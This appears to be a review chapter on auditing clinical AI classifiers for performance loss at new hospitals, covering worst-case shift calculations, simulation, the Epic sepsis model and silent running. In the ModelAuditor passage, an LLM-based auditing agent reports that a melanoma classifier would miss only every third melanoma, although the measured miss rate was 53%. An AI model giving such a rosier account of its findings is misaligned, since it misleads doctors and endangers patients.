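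Suppose experts find that a mole classifier relies on the paper tag in 30% of photographs and on the lesion in the rest, where it is right 90% of the time. They expect the tags at a second clinic to match the diagnosis only half the time, so they forecast that accuracy will fall from 91.5% to 78%. Accuracy there is actually 84%. Staff check the tags and find that 70% match the diagnosis, which explains the result, since 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%. The experts had described the model correctly but misjudged the clinic's tags, and staff could tell this only because the experts had recorded their assumptions as well as the final figure.

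An expert's forecast also needs a baseline for comparison. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite a systematic review of deep-learning models in radiology, in which most models tested on outside data lost some performance and many lost enough to matter clinically. An expert who predicts that every model will do worse elsewhere will therefore usually be right, even without having learned anything about the model.

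In the made-up example below, experts forecast how many percentage points of sensitivity a classifier will lose at four hospitals. A colleague who has not examined the model predicts a loss of six points at each one.

| Hospital | Experts' forecast | Colleague's forecast | Measured loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Average error of the forecast | 1.75 | 4.5 | |

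Examining the model helped in this example, but real results would be noisier. If a classifier finds 80 of 100 melanomas at a hospital, the 95% interval for its sensitivity extends about eight points either side. Narrowing that margin to three points requires about 680 melanomas. At a practice where 2% of lesions are malignant, that means labelling about 34,000 lesions.

Several of the audits described earlier had both experts and outside data, but the experts made no forecast that could be scored against that data. The newsgroup experiment came closest to such a test, but its crowd workers only had to pick the better of two classifiers.

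### The worst case under a shift that experts name

Without data from the new site, auditors can still calculate how badly a model would do if a particular practice changed. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, have the user sort the variables into those whose distribution must stay fixed (Z), those that may change (W) and the rest (V). The distribution of the data then factors as

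P(V, W, Z) = P(V | W, Z) · P(W | Z) · P(Z)

and only the middle factor changes. If Z is the patient's age and whether they have sepsis, and W is whether a doctor orders a certain blood test, the shift describes a hospital with the same patients but different testing habits.

The user also chooses a fraction f of the evaluation data. The software looks for the subset of that size on which the model has the highest average loss, while keeping the distribution of Z the same as in the full data:

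worst-case loss = max over h of (1/f) × E[ h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z) ], with E[ h | Z ] = f

Here μ is the model's expected loss for patients with given values of W and Z, and h is the share of those patients that the subset keeps. A smaller f allows a larger shift, because any kind of patient can become up to 1/f times as common.

For a small example, take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick, and let f be one half.

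| | Patients | Model's error rate | Kept in the worst half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sick, tested | 60 | 10% | 10 |
| Sick, not tested | 40 | 40% | 40 |
| Healthy, tested | 90 | 20% | 90 |
| Healthy, not tested | 810 | 2% | 360 |

The error rate is 5.6% overall and 8.4% in the worst half. Doctors test 60% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in the full sample, but 20% of each in the worst half, where knowing whether a doctor ordered the test therefore doesn't help predict who is sick. An expert can judge whether there is a hospital where doctors test the sick and the healthy at the same rate.

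If the disease rate could vary too, the worst half would have an error rate of 9.2%, but a fifth of its patients would be sick instead of a tenth. The error rate would then reflect both the change in testing and a change in patients that nobody had specified. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw this problem with a real diagnostic model. When they let all the inputs shift, the worst case had a very different age distribution.

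Experts also have to say how large a shift is believable. With f at one tenth, the example's error rate rises to 22%, because the subset contains only healthy patients who had the test and sick patients who did not. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) calls the same extreme implausible and recommends limiting the size of the shift. The head of a hospital laboratory could suggest a sensible limit based on how often nearby hospitals order the test.

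Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their calculation on a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They used 10,000 held-out emergency patients from one hospital, where doctors ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients, but doctors there ordered the test for 23%. The worst 39% of the first hospital's sample also had a 23% ordering rate, and the model's estimated accuracy on this subset was roughly equal to its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

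This is good evidence that the calculation works, but it did not test whether anyone could predict the shift. The researchers chose the shift because they knew the two hospitals differed in this way, and they took the 23% from the second hospital's records, whereas an auditor would have to guess both the shift and the figure.

The calculation has other limits:

- It can make events more or less common but can't show what happens in situations missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of intensive care, where things happen that never happen in an emergency department.
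- Small subsets are imprecise. At the data's overall sepsis rate of 2.1%, the worst tenth of 10,000 patients includes only about 21 with sepsis.
- The result depends on the measure. If the model missed 50 more of the roughly 210 sepsis cases, its accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point, so an auditor who cares about missed cases should give them more weight in the loss.

The description of the worst subset may be more useful than the number. The smaller the subset, the less test orders were correlated with sepsis, so Subbaswamy and colleagues concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. A hospital can check this warning against its own testing policy before it buys the model.

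### Simulated images and simulated patients

Auditors can imitate a shift in image data by altering the images, as in the experiment that changed the tint of 20,260 skin images. Kuhn and Buettner (2025) automated the whole process in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*. Their system, ModelAuditor, uses the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. After a practitioner describes where the classifier will be used, two copies of the language model debate which of 22 alterations, such as blur or image compression, best represent that setting. The software applies the chosen alterations to a sample of images and measures the classifier's performance again. An audit takes up to ten minutes and costs about half a dollar.

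ModelAuditor tested the SIIM-ISIC melanoma classifier under different lighting and zoom after being told that rural clinics would use it with smartphone cameras. Modest changes in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47, so the share of melanomas it missed rose from 41% to 53%. But ModelAuditor's report to the user said the classifier "would miss every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting. A doctor who read only that summary would have thought the classifier safer than it was.

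Kuhn and Buettner then tested the classifier on photographs from other hospitals, and its AUC fell by more than 15%. They treat this as confirmation of the audit. The audit correctly predicted a fall, though ModelAuditor didn't forecast its size. These photographs also differed from the training images in cropping, lighting, contrast and background all at once, so we can't tell from the fall how much each difference mattered.

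How strong to make a simulated shift is also a judgment. For one set of skin images, one copy of the language model proposed larger colour changes and heavier compression than the other, and the final settings were a compromise. People who know the clinic could set the strength better by photographing the same lesions with the phones its staff use. Kuhn and Buettner report that ModelAuditor's choice of performance measures fully matched that of independent experts, but their evidence for its choice of shifts comes from retraining models on similarly altered images.

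That evidence is encouraging, but the size of the benefit is unclear. In pathology, moving to a new hospital reduced the average AUC by 7%, and retraining on the recommended alterations recovered up to 15% of the lost accuracy. Elsewhere, Kuhn and Buettner report a recovery of 15% to 25% across their tests, and in another passage they say most of the loss was recovered. For skin images from an Australian practice, a standard set of alterations, chosen without regard to the setting, made the AUC worse than no alterations, while the tailored set improved it. So the choice of shift matters, whether a person or a program makes it.

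For models that use patient records, researchers can simulate the patients. Segal, Fieggen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Generalisation Gap*, start from a known equation for each patient's risk:

log-odds of the disease = Σ_j β_j x_j + Σ_k γ_k z_k + noise

The x_j are measurements such as age or blood pressure, and the z_k are combinations of them. The researchers can give a measurement more weight at one hospital than at another. If an expert believes a blood test is less informative about sepsis at hospitals that test everyone, they can lower its β there and see how the model changes.

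In their main experiment, Segal and colleagues simulated eight sites, held out a fifth of them, and gradually increased how much the weights varied between sites. As the variation grew, three methods that combine many decision trees lost more AUC at the held-out sites than logistic regression, which lost very little. A model can lose more AUC without being worse, though. On another simulated dataset, the best of the tree methods scored 0.884 and logistic regression 0.833, so the tree method could lose 0.05 and still match logistic regression's score.

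Segal and colleagues acknowledge that their data may lack complex correlations and rare events that occur in real patients. A simulation shows what would happen if the experts were right about how hospitals differ, so it can't reveal a difference they left out, such as an emergency department that stores its X-rays with inverted colours.

### Failures that outside data revealed

In three well-known cases, tests on outside data revealed weaknesses that internal tests had not revealed. In each case, researchers looked for the causes after the failure or at the same time.

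Zech and colleagues trained some pneumonia classifiers on films from a single hospital and others on the pooled films described earlier. The AUCs were as follows.

| Trained on films from | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested at the NIH | Tested in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |

Each classifier did clearly worse at the other large hospital. The researchers trained the pneumonia models and compared them across sites before planning the further work on how classifiers identify hospitals and departments. They discovered later still that Mount Sinai used two scanner brands. A radiographer there could presumably have told them about the scanners at the start, but the study had no step for asking one.

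The order was the same for Covid-19. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* describes how DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee built a model representative of dozens of published ones, then varied it to produce hundreds more. They set out to identify the shortcuts only after performance fell on new datasets. One of the X-ray collections included pictures cropped from figures in publications, and a reviewer who asked where the data came from might have questioned these before anyone trained a model.

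The third case is a commercial model that warns hospital staff of sepsis. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that, in the same study, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its positive predictions were correct.

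In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) include the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor among the possible explanations. A physician who had read the list of variables in advance could have objected to this as a form of leakage. But a hospital could not have known from that objection alone whether to expect an AUC of 0.63 or 0.78, and it might have tolerated 0.78.

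Epic released a revised model in 2022 and reported AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. In the 2026 study, which covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, the revised model scored between 0.82 and 0.92. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. This time the results supported the developer's figures. However, each health system had first tuned the revised model on its own past patients, so the study did not quite test a finished model at a new hospital. In effect it measured four related models, and the next hospital to tune the model will have a version that the study did not test.

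### One outside hospital is one draw

The result of an external test can depend on which hospital supplies the data. Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai classifier showed no significant loss of performance in Indiana (p = 0.27) but a clear loss at the NIH. Part of the reason is that Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that the 95% interval there ran from 0.674 to 0.838, but hospitals also differ. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of Epic's original model produced AUCs from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83.

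The four results for the revised model show how little even a large study reveals about the next hospital. They were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, each with a 95% interval of about 0.01 either side. If hospitals are like random draws from a bell curve, the 95% range for a fifth hospital is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the results, n is the number of hospitals and t is 3.18 when n is 4. This gives 0.87 ± 0.16, or anything from 0.71 to a perfect score. More patients at the same four hospitals would hardly narrow the range. More hospitals would, and so would knowing why Michigan scored 0.82 and MetroHealth, in Cleveland, 0.92.

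An expert might be able to explain such a difference and so predict where a fifth hospital will fall. Toma and Yusupov mention a case where this seems feasible. Fracture classifiers trained on patients of all ages can become useless on children's wrists because the growth plates in children's bones cause so many false alarms. An orthopaedic surgeon could identify that shift without seeing any results.

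### When hospitals count cases differently

A model can also appear to fail because the new site defines the disease differently. Epic and Wong's team tested the same model against different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which Wong's team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Yet a member of the team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

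Even within a single paper, the test datasets can define the outcome differently. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a model for general practitioners that its developers tested on data from two Dutch hospitals. In one, 37% of patients had sepsis by an older definition, and two versions of the model had AUCs of 0.80 and 0.84. In the other, 26% had sepsis by a newer definition, and the paper reports an AUC of 0.70. Both the patients and the definitions differed, so we can't tell from these figures which difference caused the gap in AUC. To find out, someone would have to relabel one hospital's patients using the other's definition and recalculate the AUC.

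Differences in labels can also make a model look better. Zech and colleagues point out that a model may score higher on outside data than on data from its original source if the original labels are noisy and a physician has picked clear examples for the outside test.

Two other choices affect the figure without changing the model. One is which patients to include. The 2026 sepsis study followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient had no blood count yet, so it excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. These patients, who became ill fastest, made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system, and the AUCs don't measure how well the model performs on them.

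The other choice is what counts as one prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Its AUC in Michigan was 0.82 when judged once per hospital visit, and 0.75 when judged on whether each score correctly predicted sepsis in the next four hours. An expert who forecast 0.75 would be exactly right by the second measure and clearly wrong by the first, although the choice between them had nothing to do with medicine. The forecast therefore has to specify the definition of the disease, the patients included and what counts as one prediction.

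### Whether a model has to work everywhere

Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for models that work everywhere. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, describe an imaginary hospital with a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection. The model works well and helps staff prevent outbreaks. A rural partner hospital adopts it and gets poor results, because only the first hospital has a programme to control antibiotic use. Futoma and colleagues say the first hospital should clearly keep using the model.

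They argue that local practice is often highly predictive. For example, many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts deaths at one hospital has partly learned how doctors and families there make that decision. A developer could remove everything local from the model, but it might then be mediocre everywhere. They think companies favour universal models partly because selling one product to many hospitals spreads the cost of development.

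An audit should therefore judge the link between local practice and death by where the model is claimed to work. By the definition used so far, the link is spurious if the claim covers other hospitals and useful if it covers only this one. An expert who rejects the model for relying on local habits may be rejecting its best feature. The link still has to last, because Futoma and colleagues insist that a model must at least work on the same hospital's future patients. The hospital they imagine would have to update its model if it ended the antibiotic programme.

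The case for testing at many sites is strongest for products like Epic's. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the revised model, and many could not collect enough sepsis cases to evaluate it quickly on their own. Tests at several sites also show which differences between sites matter. A single hospital can't learn this from its own data. Futoma and colleagues accept much of this. They write that multicentre data can help developers build models that transfer better, and that only data from the relevant patients can confirm that a model works at a new institution.

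They also expect understanding the model to help. A hospital that knows which patterns its model relies on can judge that the model would probably suit a neighbouring hospital with very similar practices. That judgement is an expert forecast of the kind described above, and it could be tested on the neighbouring hospital's data.

### Silent running and monitoring

A hospital can test a model on its own patients before anyone relies on it. In silent running, the model scores patients as they arrive, but staff do not see the scores. If they did, they might treat patients sooner and prevent some of the events the model predicted, which would make correct warnings look like false alarms. In the 2026 study, the health systems switched to Epic's revised model but kept the original scoring every patient in the background, so the researchers could compare the two directly.

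The silent period is also the time to set the alarm threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the revised model needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 in Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases than it intended. At these thresholds, only 13% of the patients flagged in Michigan developed sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon. A physician could hardly have worked out these numbers by examining the model's reasons, but running the model silently for a few weeks would provide rough estimates.

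Monitoring has to continue once the model is in use, because patients and practices change. A fall in accuracy takes time to notice. Suppose a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a month and expects the model to catch 60% of them. Chance can move the monthly figure by up to 14 points either way, enough to hide a real fall to 50%. With four months of cases, the margin shrinks to about seven points, and the hospital would probably notice the fall.

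A hospital can use the experts' list of feared shifts to shorten the delay, because it can count test orders, portable X-rays or tagged photographs every day without waiting for a diagnosis. If the experts warned that the model would suffer when doctors test more widely, a jump in the ordering rate from 11% to 23% is a reason to check the model straight away, though it doesn't prove harm. In the study by Subbaswamy and colleagues, an increase of that size caused only a small loss of accuracy.

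### What journals, guidelines and regulators ask for

Futoma and colleagues say that many medical journals require results on outside patients. Reporting guidelines instead set out what researchers should disclose. According to Toma and Yusupov, STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic tests, covers the datasets, possible bias and generalisability, among other things, and CLAIM, a checklist for radiology, covers validation and reproducibility. The 2026 sepsis study followed a third guideline, TRIPOD+AI, for prediction models. Guidelines like these can make it obvious that nobody has tested a model elsewhere, but they don't ensure that the model is good.

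This literature is less clear about what regulators require. Kuhn and Buettner write that the European Union's AI Act and guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now mandate systematic auditing of high-risk medical AI. However, they cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act and an FDA action plan from the same year, neither of which can establish what a developer must do today. Subbaswamy and colleagues, whose work the FDA partly funded, only suggest that FDA reviewers could use worst-case calculations to write warning labels.

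Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. For such a hospital, an expert review would be better than no check, but it would not provide the threshold, the number of false alarms or the AUC.

When a hospital can label only a few X-rays, experts can help choose which ones. Suppose it can label 200, a fifth of its X-rays are portable, and the experts suspect that the model makes more errors on those. A random sample of 200 would include about 40 portable X-rays. If the true error rate on portable X-rays is 12%, an estimate from those 40 would have a standard error of about five percentage points. Labelling 200 portable X-rays instead would reduce that to 2.3 points. The hospital should still label some randomly chosen X-rays, in case the problem lies somewhere the experts did not suspect.
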